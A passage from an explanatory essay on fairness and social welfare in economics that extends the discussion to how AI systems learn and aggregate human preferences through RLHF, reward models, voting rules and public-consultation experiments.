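Chang answers that they have assumed an unreasonable theory of fairness. A reasonable one would consider starvation unfair and would not entitle Bill to A. But he accepts that the availability of a third option can affect how society should rank the other two. In the example of the book, the prude has a right not to read it, so society normally ranks nobody reading it above the prude reading it. If the lewd man could otherwise read it, the prude would waive his right and read the book to prevent that. Society should then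 rank the prude reading it above nobody reading it, because he has agreed to it.

This is a sensible account of bargaining, since what people agree to depends on what will happen if they don't agree. It is harder to accept as a ranking of how good the states are. The state in which the prude reads the book seems no better or worse in itself because the lewd man could have read it instead. Chang's rule may therefore be more useful as a procedure for making decisions than as a measure of social welfare.

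Chang also describes a way to keep continuity. A planner can use information about fairness to decide how to weigh one person's well-being against another's, while always counting a gain to anyone as an improvement. For example, she could give more weight to the well-being of a worker who produced more than the other, but weigh the two equally when a lottery decided their incomes. As long as she fixes positive weights before ranking the options, she'll never choose one that makes both workers worse off than another option would. This lets her respect the distinction between luck and merit that people drew in the experiments. But she is then using more than well-being, because the ranking of the same levels of well-being can depend on how people came by their incomes.

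### Does the argument beg the question?

Coleman thinks the conflict that Kaplow and Shavell describe follows from their definitions. They treat fairness as part of welfare if people want it, and as independent of welfare if it matters whether or not people want it. Pursuing independent fairness can therefore reduce welfare, but pursuing welfare can also reduce fairness. Coleman sees no reason to count the first result against fairness without counting the second against welfare. For example, philosophers who oppose punishing an innocent person to prevent a riot already know that their position could lead to deaths, and they still hold it.

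He also rejects Kaplow and Shavell's explanation of why fairness appeals to us. As he reconstructs it, evolution and social norms gave people strong beliefs about fairness because those beliefs were useful, which undermines fairness as an independent standard. But the origin of a belief doesn't usually show that it's false. A surgeon who has lost a malpractice suit may favour a cap on damages for selfish reasons, but the cap may still be a good idea. Evolution could also have given us our concern for welfare.

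But Coleman's charge that the argument is a tautology understates what the proof shows. Both sides already agreed that fairness can make some people worse off. The proof shows that it can make everyone worse off, including the people whose unfair treatment worried us. A supporter of fairness can reply that a society could also make everyone better off by treating everyone unjustly. The two sides then disagree about whether a gain in well-being for everyone can outweigh a wrong, and the proof can't settle this because it assumes the Pareto principle.

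Hockett (2006), in *Minding the Gaps*, calls the contrast between fairness and welfare a category error. Welfare is something people can have more or less of, while fairness describes how it is distributed, so setting one against the other is like saying "warmth versus clothing". He adds in his later paper that choosing whose preferences to include, and how to combine them, is itself a judgment about distribution. Most theorists, for example, leave out animals' preferences.

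This describes maximin well but fits retribution less well. Someone who thinks a murderer deserves punishment is making a claim about what he did, and no pattern of welfare among the survivors expresses that claim. Kaplow and Shavell direct their proof at principles like retribution, so Hockett's objection doesn't refute it. The objection does show that they still need a view about distribution, which the proof doesn't provide.

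### An equal share as a measure

Economists have designed rules that give priority to the worst off and also let people's views about others affect who counts as worst off. Rafael Treibich developed one for people who care about average consumption as well as their own. It relies on the egalitarian equivalent, an idea that Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler introduced in 1978. A person's egalitarian equivalent is the share that, if everyone received it, would be exactly as good for her as the actual state.

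In the Fehr–Schmidt function from the earlier examples, with α at 1 and β at 0.25, a person's utility equals her share when everyone receives the same amount, because nobody is ahead or behind. In these states, the function gives the same result as comparing oneself with the average of the other two. Ann's utility in Unequal is 8, so she would be equally satisfied if everyone had 8. Ben and Cal each have a utility of 3, so each would be equally satisfied if everyone had 3. The egalitarian equivalents are therefore 8, 3 and 3 in Unequal and 4, 4 and 4 in Equal. A planner who gives priority to the lowest equivalent selects Equal, although maximin applied to what people receive would select Unequal.

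The equal society in the question doesn't have to be possible. Ann, Ben and Cal can't all have 8, but the number still measures how good Ann considers her situation, in units we can compare with Ben's. The planner can make this comparison without knowing how intensely either of them feels, but she has to decide that equal shares are the right basis for it, which is a judgment about fairness.

Calo-Blanco (2022), in *Fairness and unequal productive skills among other-regarding individuals*, extends the approach to people who can earn different amounts per hour. He assigns each person a hypothetical wage, which is the lowest wage that would leave her as well off as she is now if she could choose her own hours and her consumption were equal to the average. Society gives priority to whoever has the lowest hypothetical wage. A person's hypothetical wage can be low because she lacks productive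 skills or because she dislikes how her consumption compares with other people's, and the rule compensates her for both.

Calo-Blanco derives this priority from four principles. One is the strong Pareto principle, applied to full rankings. Another is that narrowing the gap in well-being between two people with the same preferences never makes things worse, if everyone else is indifferent. It sets no limit on how much the better-off person may lose for a tiny gain to the other, so anyone who finds absolute priority for the worst off too extreme has a reason to reject this principle. The other two concern people whom a change doesn't affect and the case where everyone has the same skill.

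The method doesn't work for everyone. Ben's utility in Steep is −3, so he would rather everyone had nothing than live there, and no equal share of zero or more is equivalent to Steep for him. Calo-Blanco excludes such people by assuming that anyone who has some consumption and some free time prefers her situation to having nothing. If α is 0.43, the average experimental estimate, Ben satisfies this assumption in Steep. His egalitarian equivalent in Unequal is then slightly above 4, and the rule selects Unequal.

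### Whose concerns should earn compensation?

Egalitarian equivalents depend heavily on how people feel about others. Ben receives 5 in Unequal whatever his attitude, but his egalitarian equivalent varies:

| Ben's attitude | Egalitarian equivalent in Unequal |
|---|---|
| Dislikes being behind very strongly (α = 2) | 1.0 |
| Dislikes being behind strongly (α = 1) | 3.0 |
| Cares only about his own share | 5.0 |
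| Puts a value of 0.25 on each unit the others have | 5.7 |

If Ben and Cal had equal incomes, a planner with a little more to give would give it to whichever of them disliked inequality more. An altruistic Ben would be helped last because Ann's prosperity pleases him. The measure also brings back the double counting of inequality, because it treats Cal's disapproval as hardship.

Because of cases like these, the economists Benoit Decerf and Martin Van der Linden favour a more limited role for such preferences. According to Calo-Blanco, their 2016 paper concludes that only principles of efficiency should use people's concerns about others, because otherwise society might reward extremely antisocial people. Efficiency here means the Pareto principle, which ranks one state above another if everyone prefers it. Those preferences can reflect any of people's concerns, including envy, goodwill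 and convictions about justice. When people disagree and the planner has to decide who is badly off, she ignores those concerns and looks at what each person has.

This advice favours Unequal over Equal. Ann prefers Unequal while Ben and Cal prefer Equal, so the three don't agree, and the lowest payoff is 5 in Unequal and 4 in Equal. However much Ben and Cal mind the gap, the result changes only if Ann comes to agree with them.

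But the planner can't simply follow unanimity where it exists and otherwise go by the lowest payoff. Suppose Ann's β rises to 1.5, so that she now also prefers Equal to Unequal, and consider a new state, Tilted:

| State | Payoffs (Ann, Ben, Cal) | Utilities (Ann, Ben, Cal) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Unequal | 9, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Tilted | 4.2, 4.2, 6.8 | 2.9, 2.9, 6.15 |

All three people prefer Equal to Unequal, so Equal ranks above Unequal. They disagree about Unequal and Tilted, and Unequal ranks above Tilted because its lowest payoff is higher. They also disagree about Tilted and Equal, and Tilted ranks above Equal for the same reason, which makes the ranking cyclical.

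The cycle arises because all three people want to give up 7 of their 19 units for the sake of equality. A theorist can exclude this by assuming, as Fehr and Schmidt do, that nobody has a β as high as Ann's. Ann then always prefers Unequal to Equal. The planner has a consistent rule for these states, but what Ann, Ben and Cal think is fair can't change her choice between Unequal and Equal.

Ignoring people's concerns about others can also have perverse effects. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a planner who disregards a sadist's pleasure may conclude that the sadist is badly off and give him more money, some of which he may spend on sadism. Using egalitarian equivalents avoids this result, but it compensates a person who suffers because others are doing well.

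Decerf and Van der Linden accept that compensation is sometimes appropriate. Calo-Blanco thinks it probably is when social norms or a person's background have unfairly shaped how much she minds her position. He also cites Marc Fleurbaey's argument that reaching a certain position in society can be part of someone's life plan. This is a reason to count Ben's distress at falling behind, but not to count a wish that some group should fail whatever happens to him. Neither argument helps Cal, because he isn't asking for compensation.

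### Markets with people who care about others

Arrow said that the market responds only to tastes. In *Do Social Preferences Matter in Competitive Markets?*, Heidhues and Riedel work out when this is true, using a model in which people trade goods at prices that no individual can influence.

A person in this market behaves as if she were selfish when what she buys doesn't depend on what others consume. Under standard technical assumptions, Heidhues and Riedel prove that this happens exactly when her utility has the form

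U = V(m(own goods), others' goods)

where m measures how well her own goods serve her and V rises with m. She may care a great deal about others, but her concern for them doesn't affect how she ranks bread against wine for herself. Because she can't change prices or other people's consumption by shopping differently, she does best to buy whatever maximises m. Someone who wants a bigger house than the neighbours doesn't fit this pattern, because how much she'll give up for space depends on what they have.

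When everyone's utility has this form, trade leads to the same outcomes as it would among selfish people with the same m. These outcomes are materially efficient, meaning that nobody's m can rise without somebody else's falling. But they may not be efficient by people's full rankings. A generous person may end up so rich that she would prefer some of her wealth to go to the poor, but trade alone doesn't transfer it.

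A rich person who cares about a poor neighbour can give him money, but voluntary gifts can fall short when several people care about him. Suppose two rich people each value an extra dollar for him at 60 cents. Neither will give a dollar alone, because she would lose a dollar and gain only 60 cents' worth of satisfaction. If a tax takes a dollar from each and gives him both, each loses a dollar and gains $1.20 worth of satisfaction, so all three prefer the tax.

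According to a separate result in welfare economics, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. Heidhues and Riedel show that this still holds for a broad class of people who care about others' material well-being, provided that everyone is better off when everyone's m grows in the same proportion. The condition rules out people so spiteful that they would rather everyone had nothing. It also rules out Ben if α is 1. Doubling all the payoffs in Steep then lowers his utility from −3 to −6, because the wider gap hurts him more than his larger payoff helps him. If α is 0.43, the doubling raises his utility.

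Under uncertainty, concern for others can change what people buy. Suppose Ben will be behind his neighbour if the summer is wet and ahead if it is dry. If he starts from the plan that is best for his own consumption, he loses almost nothing by moving a little consumption from the dry summer to the wet one, and he gains by being less far behind when it is wet. He therefore buys more insurance against a wet summer than a selfish person would. But if society's total resources are the same whether the summer is wet or dry, and people dislike risk, everyone can insure fully. Under a mild condition, the outcome selfish people would reach is then still an equilibrium.

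Public goods have a similar effect. A selfish person contributes to a park until another dollar would bring her only a dollar's worth of benefit. At that point, giving slightly more would leave her almost no worse off, so if she begins to care about the park's other users, she has reason to give more. Her contributions can therefore reveal a concern for others that her ordinary shopping would not.

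## Which preferences an AI system learns

Economists learn about people's concern for others from gifts, votes and experiments. Developers of AI systems mostly show people, usually called annotators, two pieces of text and ask which is better. They turn the answers into a numerical score and train the system to write text that scores well. Annotators can answer from their tastes or their values, so developers face the same choice as Arrow. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely state what role the annotators' judgments are supposed to play.

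### Learning from comparisons

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next words in a huge collection of text. At that stage it tends to reproduce whatever the text contains, including abuse. Developers then adjust it, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys RLHF using the theory of voting. In RLHF, annotators read a prompt with two possible responses and choose one. The developer fits a reward model, which scores responses, to predict the annotators' choices, then trains the language model to give responses with higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

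The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the chance that an annotator chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The chance that an annotator chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, and 88% if A's is higher by 2. Training fits the rewards to the annotators' choices, so if 60% of annotators choose A, the best-fitting difference is about 0.41 in A's favor.

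All annotators share one set of rewards, so a 60–40 split produces the same rewards whether it comes from a hundred people who all slightly prefer A and sometimes misjudge, or from sixty who firmly prefer A and forty who firmly prefer B. Halpern and colleagues explain that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That is reasonable if the question is which of two summaries is clearer, but not if Ann and Cal disagree about whether a pay gap is unjust, because neither one's view is a noisy measurement of the other's.

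Newer methods don't necessarily avoid the problem. Direct preference optimization adjusts the language model from the comparisons without a separate reward model. But Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, report that it also often assumes annotators' preferences are uniform. Some developers instead train a system on a written list of principles, but somebody still has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict.

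### What an answer records

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates three things that researchers call preferences. Welfare preferences concern only a person's own welfare. They are close to Arrow's tastes, although they would also cover Ben's humiliation, which makes his own life worse. All-things-considered preferences are about what is best overall, including moral and social considerations, so they correspond to Arrow's values. Elicited preferences are whatever a particular training method records.

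Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer who asks users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. If the developer only wants to know what would please users in the short run, counting these answers is enough. The count is much weaker evidence about whether the system ought to write such stories, because the question didn't cover the interests of copyright holders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, either because respect for other people requires taking their claims to their work seriously or because everyone would prefer such a policy once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. The second justification appeals to users' values, which the developer hasn't asked about.

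Many annotation questions call for a judgment of quality rather than a taste or value. An annotator may have to say which response is more helpful or truthful, whatever she thinks of the request. Cal could pick the better of two essays defending Unequal while disagreeing with both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments and think most RLHF data consists of them. A system trained on Cal's choices would learn what a good essay looks like but nothing about his view of distribution.

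The wording of the question put to annotators also affects why anyone should follow their answers. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developer's judgments to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what their community believes. Or they may have authority, as a representative group, to decide how the system should behave. If Cal is asked "Which best fits company policy?", he has the first role, and he is wrong whenever his answer differs from the company's. If he is asked whether most people would find a response offensive, he is reporting on other people. He gives his own verdict only when asked what the system should be allowed to produce.

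These roles call for different treatment of disagreement. Developers often check annotators by how well they agree with one another or with answers the developer has supplied. Coyne points out that low agreement may indicate error if annotators are applying company policy, but is to be expected if they represent a divided public. A developer who wants to consult citizens but screens them by agreement could remove Cal for holding a minority view.

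An answer may also record no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They tested annotators' consistency in two collections of ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

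Those figures are good evidence that the choice of annotators matters. They are weaker evidence that the remaining ratings are closer to what people value, because people who answer consistently may also hold different opinions from people who don't. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistency can hide a misunderstanding. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both would pass a consistency test. So would an annotator who always answered for themselves and one who always answered for society.

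### What happens when developers pool the answers

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a single reward model learns from people who disagree. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who she is or what she thought the question meant. If comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any number, the rewards rank the responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an annotator prefers a response to the others. This is equivalent to the points method in Arrow's club election. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics, which is much older than language models, to Ernst Zermelo.

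Suppose a user asks for a story like those of a living author. Response A copies one of her published stories almost word for word, B is a new story in a similar style, and C is a refusal. Of 100 annotators, 55 rank the responses A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. The table shows how many annotators prefer each response to each of the others:

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
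|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, copied story | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| B, new story | 45 | – | 100 | 145 |
| C, refusal | 45 | 0 | – | 45 |

B wins by 145 to 110, although 55 annotators prefer A to B. A also beats C, so it is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such an option as a known weakness of RLHF's usual objective.

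Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives rewards of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The model then predicts that 63% of annotators would choose B over A, when only 45% do. No three rewards can fit all the choices, because B always beats C, which requires a very large gap between them, but A is nearly level with both.

B is not obviously the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 45 annotators rank A last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours widely acceptable responses over ones with narrower majority support, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness.

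But B's victory depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If annotators compared only A and B, A would win by 55 to 45. When C is included, B wins only if refusals make up more than a tenth of the responses the developer draws for comparison. A language model that often refuses, in slightly different words each time, could therefore change which story wins without changing anyone's opinion of either story. Arrow's independence condition rules out this kind of influence.

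Small decisions about processing the data can also change the result. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. A response's reward then depends on how many pairs it wins. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A, the copied story, comes first. Nash learning from human feedback, a more recent method, would also choose A. It looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival, without giving each response a single score.

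Annotators who know how the method works may also have a reason to lie, much as Zaire did when he claimed the whole pie. Suppose the 55 who like the copied story claim to prefer a refusal to the new story. The totals become 110 for A, 90 for B and 100 for C, so those 55 annotators get the response they wanted.

The Borda result describes an ideal case in which a reward model can give each response any score. A real reward model can't do this because it has to score responses that no annotator has seen. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when rewards are a weighted sum of a response's features, training can produce a model that ranks a response above one that every annotator prefers to it. So a developer can violate even the weak Pareto principle without intending to.

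### Answering for oneself or for everyone

The 55 and the 45 needn't disagree about anything. Suppose all 100 annotators would most enjoy reading the copied story, and all of them think the system shouldn't copy an author's work. If the question is "Which response is better?", 55 may answer according to their own enjoyment and 45 according to how the system should behave. The developer sees a divided population, but a compromise between the two groups would combine answers to two different questions. All 100 would have chosen A if they had all answered for themselves, and B if they had all answered for society.

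Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. In a well-known collection of comparisons, some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which criterion each annotator had used. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the dangerous response above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both.

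They also trained models that predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. Wide ranges showed that the combined data mixed different standards. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom of its range, one such model preferred the dangerous response for only 13.4% of prompts and was almost as good at recognising helpful answers. A wide range is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether annotators hold different values or have answered different questions. The simplest way to find out is to tell each annotator which question to answer and record that question with her choice.

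Another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues suggests that developers should ask people what an assistant should do for everyone, rather than what they want for themselves. A company builds an assistant that helps students apply to college and asks its customers what they would like to see. Most have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less often. Suppose 80 customers each lose 1 unit of welfare by reading about the grants and 20 each gain 10. Including the information produces a net gain of 120 units, but customers prefer to leave it out by 80 to 20. If the company had asked what an assistant should tell students in general, many of the 80 might have chosen to include the grants, since they would lose little and could see that others needed the information.

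That solution relies on the majority's knowledge and goodwill. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that most annotators may be insensitive to some forms of discrimination, such as sexually demeaning images or antisemitic tropes. Asking them to judge on everyone's behalf won't help if they don't notice the harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the annotators whom the harm would affect most, partly because those annotators tend to know more about it. The developer then has to justify giving them more weight on grounds other than the annotators' answers.

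### The case for a weighted sum

Researchers who think an AI system should add up people's utilities often appeal to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which derives a weighted sum of utilities from expected utility theory and unanimity. In the version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the AI system takes the place of society, and everyone must agree about the probabilities. The weights become equal if we add Harsanyi's idea of choosing as if one had an equal chance of being anyone.

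Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the sum comes from. They use a stronger Pareto principle, under which two lotteries are equally good if they are equally good for everyone. Suppose that Ann's and Ben's utilities run from 0 to 1, and compare two coin tosses:

- **Together:** on heads, Ann gets a and Ben gets b. On tails, both get 0.
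- **Apart:** on heads, Ann gets a and Ben gets 0. On tails, Ann gets 0 and Ben gets b.

Ann has an even chance of a in both, and Ben has an even chance of b, so the tosses are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. Write V(a, b) for the overall value when Ann gets a and Ben gets b, and let V(0, 0) be 0. The first toss is worth half of V(a, b), and the second is worth half of V(a, 0) plus half of V(0, b). It follows that

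V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b)

If only Ann's outcome varies, the overall ranking must match hers, so V(a, 0) is a fixed multiple of a. The same holds for Ben, and V(a, b) is a weighted sum of a and b.

Cal might well object to treating the two tosses as equally good. In the first, Ann and Ben either both do well or both do badly, while in the second, one always does well and the other badly. Whether this difference matters to the argument depends on which preferences the utilities represent.

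If the preferences are welfare preferences, the argument holds for Ann and Ben, and Cal's concern about the gap has no influence. If they are all-things-considered preferences, Ann and Ben may prefer one toss to the other, because each can care about what the other gets. The theorem still gives a weighted sum, but it now adds up people's views about whole social states. The sum therefore includes Cal's opinion, and it gives extra weight to popular people like Dora because their friends care about them. If they are elicited preferences, the theorem's unanimity requirement is hard to justify. All 100 annotators might say that they would enjoy the copied story, but that isn't a reason to write it if all of them think the system shouldn't.

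Even if the preferences are about welfare, the sum of utilities may not be a sum of well-being. Utilities are derived from people's choices between lotteries, so they reflect attitudes to risk. If caution about risk makes utility the square root of well-being, adding utilities gives the prioritarian rule that ranked Unequal above Steep. Sen and the economist John Weymark concluded that Harsanyi hadn't justified utilitarianism. Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that "well-being" probably had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it one. She interprets the theorem as about what is better for each person, but annotators' answers often concern something else.

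RLHF doesn't compute Harsanyi's sum because, as the Pell Grant example shows, comparisons don't record how much each person stands to gain or lose. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under the Bradley–Terry model, two populations can make identical choices between two responses and still differ in which response gives them more total welfare. Researchers have recently found that asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can reveal enough to maximise any social welfare function, provided that preferences have a suitably simple structure. Developers could then use the sum, maximin or something in between, but they would still have to decide which to use and find out whether the annotators were answering for themselves.

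### Altruism, envy and other people's utility

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that machines should try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. These include preferences about other people. In a simplified version of his model, Ben's utility is his own well-being plus c times Ann's. Ben is altruistic if c is positive and malicious if it is negative. Russell follows Harsanyi in suggesting that machines should give malice no weight.

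Russell represents envy by subtracting an amount that grows with Ann's lead over Ben. If e is the strength of the envy, then

u = w(Ben) + c·w(Ann) − e·(w(Ann) − w(Ben)) = (1 + e)·w(Ben) + (c − e)·w(Ann)

Suppose Ben cares about Ann, with c at 0.25, but also envies her, with e at 1. His utility is 2 times his own well-being minus 0.75 times hers. He makes the same choices as someone without envy who values each unit of Ann's well-being at −0.375. A machine can't determine from his choices alone whether he wishes her harm or minds being worse off than she is.

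Removing malice therefore also removes envy, unless the machine has other evidence about Ben's motives. It may remove Cal's conviction too, because a weighted sum can represent his choice of Equal only by giving Ann a negative weight. Russell's model works well for including affection and excluding cruelty, but it has no term for a view about justice.

Other models give weight to another person's utility instead of her well-being, so a system helping Dora's friend would give weight to whatever Dora cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It suits a parent's concern for a child better than it suits another of their examples, a feminist who wants to uphold a norm of equality, although some models also let rewards depend on norms. They add that social influences can be oppressive. If a woman has learned always to put her husband first, a system that adopts the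 weight she gives to his utility will serve him at her expense. The designer needs a view about which influences are legitimate to decide whether the system should do this.

A system risks counting people's concern for others twice only when it combines several people's utilities. An assistant helping a woman buy a present for her friend should take all of her affection into account, but a system allocating hospital beds should not give the friend priority because of that affection.

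### Direct and social goals

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct from social alignment according to whose goals a system should pursue. A directly aligned system achieves its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns the system's effects on larger groups, including harm to people who have no part in the decision. A system that copies an author's story on request may be directly aligned with the user and still harm the author. Korinek and Balwit think direct alignment mainly needs better engineering, while social alignment calls for governance because individuals' goals conflict with those of the group. They want society to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to design new ones for AI systems themselves.

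Direct and social alignment can each involve tastes, values or both, so each requires a decision about which preferences to include. An operator may want her assistant to buy only from firms that treat their workers fairly, so her values belong among her direct goals. A regulator concerned with social goals might count only the author's lost income, not the public's opinion about copying.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should meet standards that suit its role, rather than aim at preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. For instance, a good assistant respects its user's values, doesn't pretend to know what is best when a choice is hard, and may refuse to harm somebody else. Under this proposal, Cal's view of justice counts in the negotiation over standards, but not as part of his welfare. But the negotiators will need a procedure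 for settling disagreements, and they may disagree about which procedure to use.

### Preferences about which preferences to learn

People could also decide which of their own preferences a system should learn. The researcher Stuart Armstrong took this approach in a 2019 research agenda. He proposed collecting a person's many partial and sometimes contradictory preferences and combining them into one utility function. The person's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, would help determine the weight of each of the others. If Cal wants his sense of justice to prevail over his wish for a higher income, the system would give his sense of justice more weight.

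In earlier work from 2018, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that we can't determine what people want from their behaviour alone, however much of it we observe. A man who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. An observer has to add assumptions about how people's choices relate to what they want, and these assumptions are partly value judgments.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they didn't. Many philosophers would instead use something like Harsanyi's true preferences. Franklin and colleagues reply that the demand for calm, informed reflection is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel more truly themselves in emotional moments. They also think a weak meta-preference shouldn't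 automatically override a strong ordinary one. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide how strong a meta-preference must be to override an ordinary one, and the person's own meta-preferences may not cover the case. Cal's meta-preferences also can't determine how much Ann's preferences should count.

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies the idea to humanity as a whole. He wanted a very powerful AI system to act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. The system would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. People's wishes would also guide how the system extrapolates and interprets those wishes, so the proposal explicitly includes values about values.

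This proposal comes closer than the others to the general theory Arrow had in mind. Ida might stop objecting to her neighbours if she knew them better, and Ben's envy might disappear too. But designers must choose an initial method of extrapolation before the system can find out which method people would endorse, and different initial methods may lead to different answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is far from clear how to put such principles into practice.

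Extrapolation also may not produce agreement. Ann and Cal could know all the facts, reason carefully and still disagree about whether Unequal is unjust. If the system acts only on wishes they share, it will leave the distribution unchanged, and Ann will keep her 9.

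## Asking people how an AI system should treat them and others

Developers can ask Ann and Cal which principles an AI system should follow, rather than extrapolate what the two would want. Researchers have tried this with games, votes, interviews and group discussions. People's answers can include their views on how the system should treat everybody, which annotators' comparisons often miss. But whoever runs such an exercise has to make several decisions before anyone answers, and some of those decisions favour one distribution over another.

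### Three decisions that come first

Designers have to decide whose views an AI system should count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation, and argues that designers can't leave them to the system because it needs the answers before it can consult anybody. Democracies face the same problem. For example, the voters who first decided whether women in the United States could vote were men.

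Baum uses the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive. Driving faster saves the occupants time but pollutes the air for everyone else. Suppose driving faster raises the only occupant's welfare by 2 units and lowers that of each of 100 other people by 0.05 units. The others lose 5 units in total, but a car that learns only from its occupant will still drive fast. The choice between the sum rule and maximin makes no difference here, because the car learns only one person's view.

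The way an AI system measures a person's values can change the result, even when the same person's values count. An environmentalist may drive fast although she thinks people should drive slowly. If the car copies her driving, it will go fast, and if it asks her how she ought to drive, it will save energy. Her driving reveals something close to her tastes, and her answer expresses her values. Baum thinks either could count as her true view. Designers could let her choose between the two methods, but they would still influence the outcome by setting one as the default.

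The method also affects how much weight people appear to give the future. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which measured discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a loss next year matters more than the same loss today, and at an infinite rate, next year's loss doesn't matter at all. Some of the variation comes from what people stood to gain or lose, but much of it seems to come from how researchers measured their preferences.

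Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows how aggregation can go wrong. It learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, so the people who talked to it most had the most influence, and they taught it to be obscene. Baum suggests that giving each person one vote might have worked better, although a majority could then override a minority. It would also be hard to give each AI system a vote if they ever acquired standing, because their owners could outvote everyone else by making copies.

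Baum concludes that consulting society reduces but doesn't eliminate the extent to which designers impose their own views, and that building in a fixed ethical view may be no harder to justify than consulting people. This seems a little too pessimistic. A designer who gives standing to everyone a car affects makes one contestable decision, and also setting the car's speed would add a second, made on their behalf. People with standing can later extend it to others, as male voters did for women, but those without it depend on somebody else to raise the matter. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and people who don't yet exist can take part only if somebody speaks for them.

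### Choosing a principle without knowing one's position

Even people with standing may choose whatever principle benefits them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tried to prevent this with Rawls's idea of having people choose without knowing who they will be. They recruited 2,508 people online and analysed the answers of 2,101, after excluding those who misunderstood the instructions.

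Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from fields of different quality, with help from an AI assistant. The other three players were bots, although in most of the studies the participants thought they were people. The participant chose which of two principles the assistant would follow, either helping the players with the worst fields or maximising the total harvest by helping those with the best. The choice resembles the one between Unequal, which maximin favours, and Steep, which has the higher total. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the others chose behind the veil.

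| Study | Participants recruited | Difference from the first study | Odds ratio for helping the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | – | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with moving figures | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No reliable effect |

The odds ratio compares participants behind the veil with those who knew their field. With a ratio of 2.6, for example, the share who help the worst off would rise from 50% to 72%. The first study's estimate is very imprecise, so the figures from the two large studies are more reliable.

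Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the worst off, had benefited from it, and would now do better by switching principles. In this group, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field when they chose. Weidinger and colleagues see this as support for Rawls's claim that people go on endorsing what they chose behind the veil.

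Self-interest is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. Many of the people who knew they had a poor field had probably chosen to help the worst off because they would benefit, so they had no reason to keep that principle once they had a good field. The extra round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping a principle.

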